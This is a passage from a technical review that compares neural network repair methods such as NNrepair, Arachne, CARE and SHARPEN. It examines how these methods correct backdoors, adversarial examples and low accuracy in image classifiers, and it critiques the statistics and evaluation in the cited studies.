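The difference between the repair results for the two MNIST attacks makes some sense. Every triggered image has the same square in the same place, so a correction that works for a handful of them has a good chance of working for the rest. FGSM changes each image differently, and a last-layer repair uses only five failing inputs per class, so its correction is less likely to work for other images. The backdoor repair's much worse result on CIFAR-10 is harder to explain, because that network differs from the MNIST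 one in size, data and quality of training.

### Are the accuracy gains real?

The paper's best accuracy gain, 0.20 points, means 20 more images classified correctly out of 10,000. That is about as large as the standard error. If a network's true accuracy is 96.34%, its measured accuracy on 10,000 randomly drawn images will typically vary by about 0.19 points. For CIFAR-10, the gain of 0.16 points is less than half the standard error of 0.39. The stronger digit classifier got two more images right after repair.

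This comparison is too crude to settle the matter, though. The original and repaired networks classified the same 10,000 images, so most of the luck in drawing the test set affects both equally. The strength of the evidence depends on how many errors the repair corrected and how many it introduced. If each change were equally likely to help or harm, a repair that changed 20 classifications between right and wrong would have about a one in a million chance of correcting all 20. A repair that corrected 120 errors and introduced 100 new ones would have the same net gain, but a surplus at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

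A paired test, such as McNemar's, makes this calculation from two counts: the test inputs that the network classifies correctly only after repair, and those it classifies correctly only before. In their comparison of repair methods, You and colleagues record both, as the repair rate and the negative flip rate. Usman and colleagues give only the change in accuracy, which is the difference between the two counts, so their readers cannot run the test.

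The larger gains do not depend on this, because a net gain of 200 or more images in 10,000 would pass a paired test at the usual 5% level even if the result for every image had changed. Both backdoor results, FGSM on MNIST and the appendix figure for CIFAR-10 are large enough, but the +0.34 in the main text is not.

### Choosing the best setting on the test set

Each entry in the table is also the best of many settings, chosen by its result on the test set. For the accuracy case, Usman et al. tried two layers, four ways of combining experts, and the F1 filter on and off, for a total of 16 settings. For the attacks, they also varied the number of ordinary passing inputs, which gave up to 64 settings. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, and You et al. list evaluation on the test set among the reasons practitioners distrust published repairs.

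The appendix also gives accuracies on the training data, which can be used instead of test accuracy to choose the repair settings. Chosen this way, the weaker digit classifier keeps its gain of 0.20 points and the CIFAR-10 classifier keeps its 0.16, but the stronger digit classifier goes from a gain of 0.02 to a loss of 0.01. In the FGSM cases, choosing by accuracy on attacked training images gives the +10.40 setting for MNIST and the +2.00 setting for CIFAR-10. Selection on the test set therefore did not create these gains, although training data is an imperfect substitute for a separate validation set because the repair uses some of it.

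In the backdoor case, by contrast, the setting with the highest training accuracy barely repairs the digit classifier, leaving it with 10.74% accuracy on triggered images. Another setting reached 55.94%, but a defender with only ordinary images would have no reason to choose it, since it makes the network worse on everything they can measure.

The F1 filter has the same limitation, because it evaluates experts on the training data. In the backdoor case, it rejected all ten last-layer experts for MNIST, and the repair achieved the 45.56-point gain only with the filter off. The filter is essential for improving ordinary accuracy. Without it, the merged last-layer repair reduced the weaker digit classifier's accuracy from 96.34% to 84.55%. In the FGSM case, the filter's evaluation included attacked training images, and it kept nearly all the experts.

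Two of the four ways of combining experts also failed completely against the MNIST backdoor. With last-layer repair, the naive and voting strategies stayed at 10.37% or 10.38% whatever the other settings, while the confidence and merged strategies reached 55.94%. The difference probably comes from how the strategies resolve conflicts between experts. When a 3 carries the trigger, for example, the expert for 3 now classifies it correctly, but the expert for 7 still classifies it as a 7. The naive strategy then falls back on the original network, which has the backdoor. The voting strategy uses the votes of the other experts, whose outputs for 3 and 7 are unchanged, so they vote for 7. Only the confidence and merged strategies compare the corrected output for 3 directly with the output for 7.

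A defender who had some correctly labelled triggered images for validation would easily see the difference between 10% and 56%, but would find it harder to predict the exact result. With the confidence strategy, results ranged from 49.47% to 55.94% across the four numbers of ordinary passing inputs tried, so "about half" is a safer summary than 56%.

### Ordinary passing inputs

In the attack cases, Usman and colleagues tried adding 0, 10, 50 or 100 passing inputs from the clean training set. These are the results for last-layer repair on MNIST, using the confidence strategy without the filter:

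| Ordinary passing inputs | Backdoor: triggered images | Backdoor: clean images | FGSM: attacked images | FGSM: clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 10.38% | 98.63% | 28.37% | 97.87% |
| 0 | 50.35% | 94.97% | 36.17% | 93.59% |
| 10 | 52.46% | 94.56% | 38.70% | 94.74% |
| 50 | 55.94% | 95.52% | 38.01% | 95.39% |
| 100 | 49.47% | 96.11% | 36.02% | 95.63% |

Using 100 ordinary inputs instead of none raised clean accuracy by 1.14 points in the backdoor case and by 2.04 in the FGSM case. Usman and colleagues conclude that more ordinary inputs tend to weaken the repair while protecting clean accuracy. But the first 10 or 50 also improved the repair, which weakened only when more were added.

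Some of these changes may be due to chance. Usman and colleagues randomly selected the few inputs used to create each last-layer expert, and they report one value per setting without showing how much it would vary with a different selection.

The headline figures come from the settings with the highest accuracy on attacked images, regardless of how much accuracy was lost on clean ones, so they do not always reflect the best trade-off. On MNIST, the confidence strategy with 100 ordinary inputs and the filter on gained 8.64 points against FGSM and lost 1.80 points of clean accuracy. The headline setting gained 10.40 points and lost 3.14. A user who mostly expects ordinary images would prefer the smaller repair.

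### Why neither layer was best throughout

Last-layer repair worked much better than inner-layer repair against the backdoors. The best inner-layer repairs gained only 1.81 points on MNIST and 0.81 on CIFAR-10, but they barely changed clean accuracy. For improving low accuracy, inner-layer repair worked better on both digit classifiers, while last-layer repair worked better on CIFAR-10.

A likely reason is that only a last-layer solution has to correct the final answer. An inner-layer solution can satisfy its activation pattern and still lead to the attacker's label. Last-layer repair is therefore more forceful, which helps when a single trigger causes thousands of identical errors but does more harm than good when the mistakes are few and varied. In the accuracy case, each last-layer expert had just five passing images to protect what the network already got right, whereas inner-layer repair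 used at least a hundred per class.

Usman and colleagues write that inner-layer repair seems to preserve clean accuracy better than last-layer repair. But their best inner-layer result for FGSM on MNIST lost more accuracy on clean images (4.15 points) than it gained on attacked ones (3.87 points). A different inner-layer setting gained 2.00 points on attacked images and lost 0.22 on clean ones. On CIFAR-10, inner-layer repair has a clear advantage against FGSM if the appendix figure is used instead of the one in the main text, since no last-layer repair in that case gained more than 0.27 points.

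They conclude that different networks and failures may need repairs at different layers, and suggest that better fault localisation might show which layer to repair. For now, the user has to try both inner-layer and last-layer repair. They still consider inner-layer repair more promising for large networks, although most of the large gains came from repairing the last layer.

### Running costs

Usman and colleagues ran the experiments on an ordinary computer with an Intel Core i5 processor and 16 GB of memory. Generating the constraints takes 15 to 60 minutes per expert, or 2.5 to 10 hours for ten experts processed one after another. The analysis for inner-layer repair of the CIFAR-10 classifiers did not finish within the time limit when it used 100 ordinary inputs.

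On the weaker digit classifier, a full set of last-layer experts added 4% to the running time. A full set of inner-layer experts made classification take nearly eight times as long, and keeping only three of them reduced this to about three times. Those three experts produced the gain of 0.20 points, or 20 more correct digits in 10,000. Merging them into one network adds no running time but gains only four digits. For the backdoor repair, the merged version matches the unmerged version's 55.94% accuracy on triggered digits and lowers accuracy on clean digits by 3.16 points instead of 3.11.

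### A second set of results

There is little independent evidence on how well NNrepair works. You et al. list it among their 36 methods, but it is not one of the 16 they tested. It was recent enough to be selected, so it must have been one of the 19 they could not reproduce or adapt, even though Usman et al. published their code and the solver's solutions.

*Causality-based Neural Network Repair* (2022), the paper that introduced CARE, reports a run of NNrepair on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from the original experiments. On average, NNrepair reduced the attack success rate by 19.3% and clean accuracy by 5.9%. In the original backdoor experiments, accuracy on triggered images rose by an average of 24.7 points and clean accuracy fell by 1.9. Attack success should fall at least about as far as accuracy on triggered images rises, because an image that gets its true label no longer gets the attacker's.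 NNrepair therefore did worse on both measures in the later run. CARE's developers were promoting a competing method and had no particular incentive to find NNrepair's best settings, but a user without a triggered validation set would not find them easily either.

### What "no knowledge of the poison" leaves out

Usman and colleagues claim that NNrepair needs no knowledge of the poison. This is true in the sense that the user doesn't have to specify where the square is, what it looks like, or that 7 is the attacker's label. But the user must supply triggered images, which are labeled 7 in the poisoned training set, so somebody must first find and relabel them.

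A last-layer repair needs few relabelled images, at most 50 with five failing inputs per class, plus any needed to choose the settings. But a defender who can pick all the triggered images out of the training set could also delete them and retrain. Repair is more useful to someone who has caught a few triggered images and lacks the resources or the training data to retrain.

The later paper *AntidoteRT* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022), which shares four of NNrepair's five authors, presents a defence that also needs triggered images with known labels, and describes this as a limitation. It assumes that a tester could find such images by noticing odd mistakes. A backdoored network is accurate on clean data, so most of the inputs it gets wrong during testing are likely to be triggered ones. This is reasonable if the test data contains triggered images, but an attacker who waits until the network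 is in use will not provide any.

AntidoteRT does not change the network's weights. It learns which neuron values accompany misclassification, flags new inputs that produce them, and blanks out the pixels that seem to form the trigger. Its tests used the same kind of white-square trigger and the same attacker's labels, 7 and "horse", but different networks. Accuracy on other triggered digits was 85.76% when the method learned from 1,250 triggered digits and 30.99% when it learned from 50. A method that learns from triggered images can therefore depend heavily on how many the defender has, and nobody has reported the equivalent measurement for NNrepair.

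The same experiments included Neural Cleanse, which needs no triggered images. It reached 90.90% accuracy on triggered MNIST digits, compared with NNrepair's 55.94% on its own network, and lost about four points of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it identified the wrong target label and repaired nothing, and on German road signs it classified only 3.77% of the triggered images correctly. Labelled triggered images can therefore be useful, but Neural Cleanse did better without them on MNIST, the only data set where NNrepair removed much of a backdoor.

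## Why low overall accuracy is hard to repair

NNrepair's best accuracy repair gave a net gain of 20 correctly read digits on a classifier that had misread 366. It corrected about half of the errors caused by a backdoor in another digit classifier. This may be because a backdoor causes thousands of errors through a single pattern, so a few weights may account for them all. Ordinary errors may have many unrelated causes. A network might misread one 4 because its top is closed, and one 7 because it has a crossbar that was rare in the training data. A change that corrects the 4 does not help with the 7, and it may make the network misread some 9s as 4s that it had read correctly before.

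This is a hypothesis, and researchers make different assumptions about it. According to *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026), a post from a software research lab, the cause of a network's misbehaviour is spread across its weights. Ren, Yu and colleagues argue in *Few-Shot Guided Mix for DNN Repairing* (2020) that in a network with complicated connections, a faulty weight's influence spreads so widely that looking for the weight is futile. Sun and colleagues assume instead that a few critical neurons are often responsible.

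Testing the hypothesis directly is difficult because nobody has a list of true causes to compare with. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a network's mistakes emerge from training, unlike bugs in ordinary code, which programmers write. Developers also have little help in finding the causes. An interview study, *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025), found that existing tools are mostly for building and training models and often do little to explain unexpected behaviour. Sohn and colleagues' experiments with their repair method, Arachne, come fairly close to testing the hypothesis.

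### Arachne and the test of scattered errors

Arachne takes a trained classifier, a few failing inputs and 200 passing inputs. It changes only weights that lead into the output layer. The CIFAR-10 classifier in the experiments has 40,960 of these. Arachne chooses among them using two measures. The gradient measures how much a small change in the weight would change the loss on the failing inputs. The forward impact is the weight multiplied by the value of the neuron it comes from, which is what the weight currently contributes to the output. Arachne takes the 20 weights per failing input with the largest gradients, then keeps those that no other candidate beats on both measures. With five failing inputs, about five weights remain.

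Particle swarm optimisation then looks for new values. The program creates 100 candidate sets of values, called particles, and moves each one repeatedly towards a mixture of the best values it has found so far and the best that any particle has found. The score for each candidate is

fitness = (N_patched + 1)/(L_fail + 1) + (N_intact + 1)/(L_pass + 1)

where N_patched is the number of failing inputs that are now correct, N_intact is the number of passing inputs that are still correct, and L_fail and L_pass are the losses on the two groups. With five failing inputs and 200 passing ones, the left-hand term can never exceed 6, while the other can reach 201. The score therefore favours caution. A candidate that corrects all five failing inputs can lose to one that corrects none but keeps the loss on the passing inputs slightly lower.

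Changing a single weight is sometimes enough to correct an individual error. Sohn and colleagues tested this on one misclassified image at a time. When they chose the weight by its gradient, they succeeded in 23% of runs on CIFAR-10 and 33% on German road signs. They never succeeded with a weight chosen at random from the same layer.

One experiment tested whether different errors share weights, using classifiers deliberately under-trained to make many mistakes. Arachne was given either five errors of one kind, such as cats classified as dogs, or five errors picked at random, and each version was run 30 times. On CIFAR-10, Arachne corrected between 34% and 49% of the failing inputs when they were of one kind, but only 18% when they were random. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, it corrected 19% to 36% when they were of one kind and 17% when they were random.

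The weights that Arachne selected also fit the hypothesis. For cats classified as dogs, it selected 86 different weights over the 30 runs, compared with about 163 if the runs had not overlapped at all. For random errors, it selected 145 out of a possible 168, so the runs overlapped much less.

Part of this overlap would probably appear whichever layer caused the errors. When a network mistakes a cat for a dog, the largest gradients tend to belong to weights leading into the "cat" and "dog" outputs, even if the mistake originated several layers earlier. Random errors involve all ten outputs. The experiment therefore shows that similar errors can share a correction near the output, but not that they share a cause.

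Other results count against the hypothesis. Sohn and colleagues write that repairs of random errors also succeeded less often, but their table shows the opposite in several cases. They count a repair as successful if it corrects at least one failing input without breaking any of the 200 passing ones. On CIFAR-10, 67% of the repairs of random errors succeeded, compared with 57% for the third most common kind of error. Concentrated errors were easier to correct, but correcting them raised total accuracy no more than correcting random errors did. The CIFAR-10 classifier began at 69.99% on test images and ended, on average, between 70.00% and 70.07% after repairs of one kind of error and at 70.09% after repairs of random errors.

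Repair can be hard even when the failing inputs share a pattern. The triggered CIFAR-10 images in the NNrepair experiments all contained the same square, but Usman and colleagues recovered only about 7% of the accuracy lost to the backdoor.

### Raising one class and raising the total

Arachne's repair reduced the number of cats misclassified as dogs by 27.5% on the training images and 21.3% on the test images. On average, it corrected about 90 test images of cats and introduced errors on 6, which raised accuracy on the 1,000 cats in the test set by 8.4 percentage points. But it also introduced errors on 51 images of dogs while correcting 13, and correct classifications in the other eight classes fell by 38 in total. Overall, the network classified about 8 more of the 10,000 test images correctly.

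Total accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, weighted by the number of images in each class, so a gain for cats raises it only if the other classes lose less. If a repair slightly raises the output for "cat" on every image, the network's answer changes to "cat" wherever another output was ahead by a small margin. Some of those images are cats, which the network now gets right, and some are dogs that it used to get right. Total accuracy rises only if there are more of these cats than dogs. Training has already moved the boundary to where the loss is low, so in a well-trained network the two groups near the boundary should be about the same size. An under-trained network has more room for improvement, which is how Sohn and colleagues explain the small gains they saw in some of their experiments.

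The same arithmetic applies to NNrepair's last-layer experts, which cost the weaker digit classifier nearly 12 points when merged without filtering.

Sohn and colleagues suggest that the user of a safety-critical classifier might still want higher accuracy on one label, even at the expense of less important ones. They describe Arachne as a way to shift a network's priorities until somebody can retrain it properly, and say it is not suitable for improving general accuracy.

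Their experiment on a fully trained CIFAR-10 classifier supports this. They split the test set in half, took 20 misclassified images from one half, and repaired them one at a time, keeping each successful repair before attempting the next. Arachne corrected 15 of the 20, but accuracy on the other half fell from 72.3% to 70.0%, or about 115 of 5,000 images. Some repairs helped. One that corrected a horse misclassified as a car raised accuracy by 0.28 points, while another, for a deer misclassified as a bird, lowered it by 0.64. *NeuRecover* (2022), a later method that uses the network's training history, is designed to limit how many correct answers a repair breaks.

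The classifier in that experiment was 100% accurate on its training images, so its training data contained no failing inputs. The developer of such a network cannot generate failing inputs at will, as a defender against adversarial examples can, and may have none to use for the repair until somebody labels new images. Those images have to be representative of the mistakes the network will make in future.

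### Methods that return to the training data

Most methods for improving accuracy train the network further. *MODE* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2018) treats a network as buggy for a class if its accuracy on that class is lower than expected. It compares the network's internal states on different training inputs to find the features that matter most to the mistakes, then uses a heat map of those features to choose more inputs to train on. This training can change weights throughout the network, and success means higher test accuracy.

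Usman and colleagues ran MODE on their own two networks for classifying digits. Averaged over ten runs, the weaker network's accuracy rose by 0.37 points, a net correction of 37 of its 366 errors. The stronger network's accuracy fell by 0.40 points, which added about 40 errors to its 111, and none of the ten runs improved it. NNrepair gained 0.20 points on the weaker network and 0.02 on the stronger one, but these figures are not quite comparable with MODE's, because they are the best of 16 settings and MODE's are averages. Still, both methods did worse on the stronger network, which had fewer errors to correct.

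Apricot, as Usman and colleagues describe it, first trains a set of models on reduced portions of the original training data. It then trains the faulty network further, adjusting its weights for each input towards the average weights of the models that classify the input correctly and away from those of the models that misclassify it. Its developers demonstrated it only for prediction accuracy. Apricot needs the original training data and several extra rounds of training, so it offers less of an advantage over ordinary retraining than a method that solves for a few weights.

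Targeted data augmentation alters copies of training images to resemble the failures. *DeepRepair* (2020) does this by copying the failures' visual style. It reports a significant improvement on images with 15 kinds of corruption, and better accuracy on clean images too. The improvement on corrupted images fits the hypothesis, since images with the same corruption fail for a common reason, but it is little evidence that the method would help a classifier that makes assorted mistakes on ordinary images.

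Ren and colleagues' method, FSGMix, also uses failing images, but it mixes standard alterations such as rotation and contrast changes. For each failing image, it finds the mixture that makes the network classify the image correctly. It then fits a probability distribution to these mixtures, samples new mixtures to alter the training images, and trains the network on the original and altered images.

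To test it, Ren and colleagues degraded the CIFAR-10 test images and kept those that their classifier then got wrong. They used 1,000 of these for the repair and the rest for testing, so the original network's accuracy on the test images was zero by construction. These are the accuracies after repair, averaged over ten runs:

| Method | Trained on failing images only | Trained on failing images and original training data |
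|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 13.71% | 15.42% |
| AugMix (random mixtures) | 22.30% | 26.30% |
| FSGMix | 26.89% | 27.17% |

Random guessing among the ten classes would get about 10% of these images right, and plain fine-tuning did only a little better. Learning the mixtures from the failures helped most when the original training data was unavailable. When that data was available, FSGMix was less than one percentage point ahead of AugMix. FSGMix scored between 18.90% and 23.13% on images degraded by other mixtures.

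Ren and colleagues do not report accuracy on clean images. Their test set contains only images that the original network misclassified, so a repair cannot lower the score. A repaired network that scores 27% on this test could be more or less accurate overall than the original.

### Repair against plain fine-tuning

Any method for improving accuracy should do better than the obvious alternative, which is to train the network a little further on the same inputs. Sohn and colleagues made this comparison with the five failing and 200 passing inputs that they gave to Arachne. The table shows what happened to the 10,000 test images in each set when they targeted the most common kind of error:

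| Test set and method | Images corrected | Images broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Arachne | 106.2 | 97.8 | +8.4 |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuning | 549.0 | 452.0 | +97.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Arachne | 67.0 | 88.8 | −21.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fine-tuning | 140.8 | 122.1 | +18.7 |

Fine-tuning improved total accuracy more on both sets, but it also changed far more answers. Under the paired test described earlier, a single repair with Arachne's CIFAR-10 counts would be indistinguishable from chance, while a gain like fine-tuning's on CIFAR-10 would be clear.

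The experiment favoured fine-tuning in two ways. The classifiers were under-trained, so almost any further training might have helped them. Sohn and colleagues also stopped fine-tuning when accuracy on the test set began to fall, so they used the same data to decide when to stop and to measure the result. Even so, fine-tuning did not always correct the errors it was given. For one kind of road-sign error, it corrected only 10% of the failing inputs, while Arachne corrected 52%.

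You and colleagues found that methods that work on the data or the training process improved correctness most, which is another reason to prefer further training if the aim is higher overall accuracy. Usman and colleagues concede that retraining can work better than NNrepair on low-quality models, and say that the value of their method still needs to be tested against fine-tuning. A small weight repair makes more sense for a developer who must correct particular mistakes and wants to change as little else as possible.

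### Why later general methods leave accuracy out

Three later methods (CARE, DefEnSyn and Sun and colleagues' SHARPEN) address several kinds of failure but not low overall accuracy. CARE and SHARPEN instead repair unfairness, which Sun and colleagues measure by how much a network's predictions differ between groups, such as men and women. A repair can reduce this difference without making any prediction more accurate, so it can succeed even if clean accuracy falls by an acceptable amount.

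SHARPEN's method of finding suspect neurons would also be awkward to apply to low accuracy. In Sun and colleagues' example of a backdoor repair, it compares the faulty network with a clean one on the same triggered input. To repair low accuracy this way, a developer would need a network that already classifies the difficult images correctly, and could use that network instead of repairing the faulty one.

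A method may still work on a task that its experiments left out, and other researchers have since used CARE on ordinary wrong predictions. Arachne also corrects wrong predictions, but 15 such corrections lowered a fully trained classifier's accuracy on other images by 2.3 points.

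## Searching for new weights in the suspect neurons

Arachne searches for new weights for the suspect neurons instead of using a constraint solver. CARE, INNER and SHARPEN also optimise these weights, but their developers tested them on attacks too. CARE and SHARPEN can change several layers at once.

A search needs only a number for how badly each candidate network behaves. NNrepair had to express a failure as linear constraints on one layer, but a search can run the candidate and count its mistakes, so it can work on any failure that can be counted. Unlike the solver, a search offers no guarantee for the inputs used in the repair, and failing to find a solution does not prove that none exists. The more weights a search may change, the more candidates it has to try, so all three methods first choose a small set of neurons.

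### CARE: forcing each neuron to a value

*Causality-based Neural Network Repair* treats a network as a chain of causes and effects. To measure how much a hidden neuron x contributes to a failure, CARE holds it at a fixed value β, runs a sample of inputs through the network and averages a measure y of the misbehaviour:

effect of x = E[y | do(x = β)]

The "do" means that CARE sets the neuron's value itself instead of waiting for inputs that happen to produce it. For a backdoor, y is the network's output for the attacker's class. If forcing one neuron to a high value raises the output for 7 on nearly every digit, that neuron is a suspect. CARE scores every hidden neuron and takes the top 10%. (Its developers say that a gradient, the usual alternative, captures only statistical correlation. But a gradient also measures the effect of changing a neuron, just for a very small change.)

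CARE then adjusts the weights of the chosen neurons with a particle swarm, as Arachne does. Each of its 20 particles has a position x, which is one set of weights, and a velocity v. In every round,

v ← 0.8·v + r₁·(p − x) + r₂·(g − x), and then x ← x + v

where p is the particle's own best position so far, g is the whole swarm's best, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 0.41. (The paper starts every particle at the original weights with zero velocity. By these equations none of them would ever move, so the software must add some variation.) The best position is the one with the lowest value of

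fitness = (1 − α)·UB + α·(1 − accuracy)

UB stands for undesirable behaviour, which for a backdoor is the attack success rate. CARE's developers set α to 0.2 for backdoors. A network with 98% attack success and 97% accuracy then scores 0.79, and one with 1% attack success and 96% accuracy scores 0.016. If the finished repair lowers accuracy by more than 3%, CARE rejects it, and the user has to try again with a larger α.

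The CARE experiments used three fairly small networks with planted backdoors, one each for German road signs, handwritten digits and clothing. The trigger was a white square of 4 by 4 pixels. CARE changed only the fully connected layers near the output and took eight or nine minutes per network. It reduced attack success from over 98% to under 1%, while clean accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +0.6 points. In the comparison with NNrepair described earlier, CARE reduced attack success by 99.9% and accuracy by 1.5%.

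CARE's defender does not know the trigger and reconstructs one from the network with an existing technique, so he needs less than NNrepair's defender, who must have triggered images. CARE's developers measured the final attack success rate on test images stamped with the reconstructed trigger. This measurement is flawed because the search, by their description, also scored candidates on triggered test images and so minimised the number they report. They do not report whether the attacker's own trigger, a white square, still worked.

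Besides backdoors, they repaired unfair predictions and violations of safety rules in aircraft collision-avoidance networks, but not adversarial examples.

### INNER: finding neurons with probes

In *Interpretability based Neural Network Repair*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested INNER on the same three failures that NNrepair covers: backdoors, adversarial attacks and wrong predictions. INNER uses model probes to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the misbehaviour, a step Chen and colleagues call neuron routing. A probe is usually a small classifier trained on the values inside a network to find out what they reveal about the answer. INNER then optimises the neurons it has identified as suspect.

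Chen and colleagues developed INNER because earlier repairs could fix one failure and worsen another. Some left networks with uneven accuracy across classes, and others made them easier to fool with small perturbations. They report that INNER preserves accuracy, fairness and robustness, and that other repair methods also improve when they use the neurons INNER finds. However, correcting wrong predictions does not necessarily raise overall accuracy, as Arachne's 15 corrections showed.

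### SHARPEN: ranking neurons by Shapley value

Sun and colleagues rank neurons with Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing credit. Suppose the output for "speed limit" is 0 when neither neuron A nor neuron B is active, 4 with only A active, 2 with only B, and 10 with both. Neuron A adds 4 if it is activated first and 8 if it is activated second, so its Shapley value is the average, 6. Neuron B adds 2 or 6, so its value is 4. The two values add up to 10, the output with both neurons active.

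For n neurons there are 2ⁿ combinations, far too many to consider in a real network. SHARPEN uses an approximation called Deep SHAP, which sends contributions backwards from the output to the inner layers in a single pass. It measures each neuron against its typical values on a pool of benign inputs.

For a backdoor, SHARPEN makes this calculation on the same triggered image in both the backdoored network and a clean one. A neuron's suspicion score is the absolute difference between its two Shapley values, and a layer's score is the average of its neurons' scores. SHARPEN first picks the layers with the highest scores and then the top K neurons in each. In a test on one backdoored CIFAR-10 network, the repair worked best with K = 20.

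In their case study, Sun and colleagues found that the last two fully connected layers of an image classifier scored highest, and they added two late convolutional layers that also scored fairly high. In a convolutional layer, SHARPEN traces a suspect value to the filter that produced it, and from there to individual weights. In their worked example, a weight of 0.73 multiplies an input of 1.62, adding about 1.18 to a suspicious neuron's sum. If that is one of the largest terms in the sum, the weight becomes a candidate for repair.

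The clean network in the example is the same network before the attack. Sun and colleagues trained their classifiers for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and then for 10 more with poisoned images added, so they had the clean version. A defender who receives a poisoned network from a dishonest trainer would not have that version. He could train another clean network, but neuron 128 in one network need not correspond to neuron 128 in another that started from different random weights, so subtracting their scores would mean little. A defender who does have the clean version could usually use it instead of repairing the poisoned one.

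Sun and colleagues also describe the method more generally as comparing failing inputs with benign ones, which would not require a second network. But their algorithm as written takes a clean model, and they do not explain what replaces it in an adversarial repair, where nobody has tampered with the network.

### What SHARPEN minimises, and how

The search looks for a set of changes, δ, to the weights of the suspect neurons. It tries to make the following objective as small as possible:

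D(δ) = w_pro·L_pro(δ)/L_pro(0) + w_acc·L_acc(δ) + w_act·L_act(δ)/L_act(0) + w_reg·‖δ‖²

The w's are weights that the user chooses, and dividing by the value at δ = 0 puts a term on a scale that starts at 1. The four parts are:

- L_pro, the property loss, measures how much of the failure remains.
- L_acc, the accuracy loss, is the drop in accuracy on benign inputs, or zero if accuracy has not dropped.
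- L_act, the activation loss, is the mean squared difference between the repaired network's internal values on failing inputs and the original network's values on benign inputs. It pushes the network to process a triggered image as it would an ordinary one.
- ‖δ‖², the sum of the squared changes, penalises large changes to the weights.

For backdoors, Sun and colleagues count accuracy twice. Their L_pro combines clean accuracy, weighted 40, with attack success, weighted 5. The separate accuracy term has a weight of 20, the activation term a weight of 1, and the size of the changes a weight of 0.001.

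SHARPEN minimises D with CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. In each round, CMA-ES draws a group of candidate δs at random from a bell-shaped distribution, N(m, σ²C). The centre of the search, m, starts at zero. σ sets how far the candidates spread, and the covariance matrix C sets the shape of the spread. CMA-ES computes D for each candidate, ranks them, and moves m towards the better ones. It also changes C so that the next candidates vary more in the directions that worked. For example, if raising two weights together helps but raising either alone does harm, later candidates tend to raise both.

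Because CMA-ES uses only the ranking, D can include counts that change in jumps and have no useful gradient, such as the number of triggered images that still get the attacker's label. However, C has an entry for every pair of weights, with about 5,000 distinct entries for 100 weights and 500,000 for 1,000, so SHARPEN needs to narrow down the neurons first.

The choice of search method may matter less than the choice of neurons. Sun and colleagues replaced CMA-ES with another gradient-free optimiser, RACOS, in their unfairness repairs. RACOS reduced unfairness by 87.40% on average, compared with 78.05% for CMA-ES, but it also reduced accuracy by 3.02%, compared with 1.84%.

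### Results against three kinds of backdoor

Sun and colleagues tested SHARPEN on three standard image classifiers: VGG13 for CIFAR-10, ResNet18 for 43 kinds of German road sign, and VGG16 for ImageNet10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. They attacked each one with three backdoors. BadNets adds a patch of pixels, Blend overlays a faint watermark, and WaNet warps the whole image slightly. They set aside 1,000 test images for the repair and measured attack success on the rest.

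They compared SHARPEN with CARE, INNER and four other methods. IR adjusts influential neurons by gradient descent, AI-Lancet reverses the signs of suspect neurons' values, and APRNN solves for guaranteed corrections by linear programming. SAU, the only specialist in backdoors, removes them with a form of adversarial training. Each method gets the score

Score = change in accuracy − change in attack success

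with both changes as percentages. A repair that eliminates the backdoor without affecting accuracy scores 100. The changes in attack success are relative to the starting value, since SHARPEN's reported fall of 99.94% from a rate of 99.38% would otherwise be impossible. The table applies the same reading to accuracy to work out where each network ended up. (If the accuracy changes are in points, the final accuracies move by about a point at most.)

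| Network | Backdoor | Attack success, SHARPEN | Clean accuracy, SHARPEN | Score, SHARPEN | Best other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | BadNets | 97.3% → 0.9% | 86.1% → 85.6% | 98.52 | 87.91 (APRNN) |
| VGG13 | Blend | 98.8% → 1.9% | 86.2% → 85.5% | 97.30 | 98.24 (APRNN) |
| VGG13 | WaNet | 94.5% → 1.0% | 85.6% → 84.4% | 97.49 | 99.31 (CARE) |
| ResNet18 | BadNets | 99.4% → 0.1% | 86.9% → 93.0% | 106.90 | 118.50 (INNER) |
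| ResNet18 | Blend | 99.9% → 0.0% | 86.1% → 86.5% | 100.40 | 91.19 (IR) |
| ResNet18 | WaNet | 92.8% → 0.0% | 87.9% → 93.7% | 106.50 | 100.50 (IR) |
| VGG16 | BadNets | 94.6% → 0.2% | 90.7% → 80.4% | 88.54 | 91.60 (SAU) |
| VGG16 | Blend | 99.8% → 13.0% | 88.2% → 85.9% | 84.32 | 82.21 (APRNN) |
| VGG16 | WaNet | 84.3% → 9.3% | 87.5% → 85.7% | 86.96 | 102.90 (SAU) |

SHARPEN has the best average score on each network, but the best score in only four of the nine cases. One of its five losses is doubtful, because INNER's score of 118.50 includes an accuracy gain of 19.86% on a network that was already 86.89% accurate, which would bring its accuracy to over 100%. The same figure affects the paper's main claim that SHARPEN beats the best competitor by up to 10.56, because 10.56 is its lead over INNER's average on ResNet18. If the 19.86 was really a loss, CARE becomes the runner-up and SHARPEN's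 lead grows to 14.5, so the mistake probably doesn't make SHARPEN look better than it is.

According to the paper's introduction, SHARPEN's accuracy losses are typically below 2%. That holds in seven of the nine backdoor cases, and the results section states that some settings exceed it. Both exceptions are on VGG16, including a loss of 11.30% with BadNets. These losses are odd, given how heavily the objective weights accuracy. By the limits used earlier to illustrate a successful repair (5% attack success and a two-point accuracy loss), SHARPEN succeeds in all six cases on the smaller images and in none of the three on VGG16.

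The score hides such differences because it gives a percentage point of accuracy the same weight as a percentage point of attack success. On VGG16 with BadNets, APRNN scores 88.11 and SHARPEN 88.54. But APRNN leaves attack success at about 11% and accuracy almost unchanged, while SHARPEN nearly eliminates the backdoor and lowers accuracy by ten points. A user might have strong reasons to prefer one or the other.

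SAU did better than SHARPEN in two of the VGG16 cases. It reduced attack success by 86.06% with BadNets and 96.29% with WaNet, and raised accuracy by 5.54% and 6.62%. It did badly elsewhere, reducing the Blend attack's success on VGG16 by only 34.24% and lowering accuracy by 60.90% when repairing WaNet on ResNet18. A method designed for backdoors can therefore beat a general one, but SAU did not do so reliably here.

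### Accuracy gains on road signs

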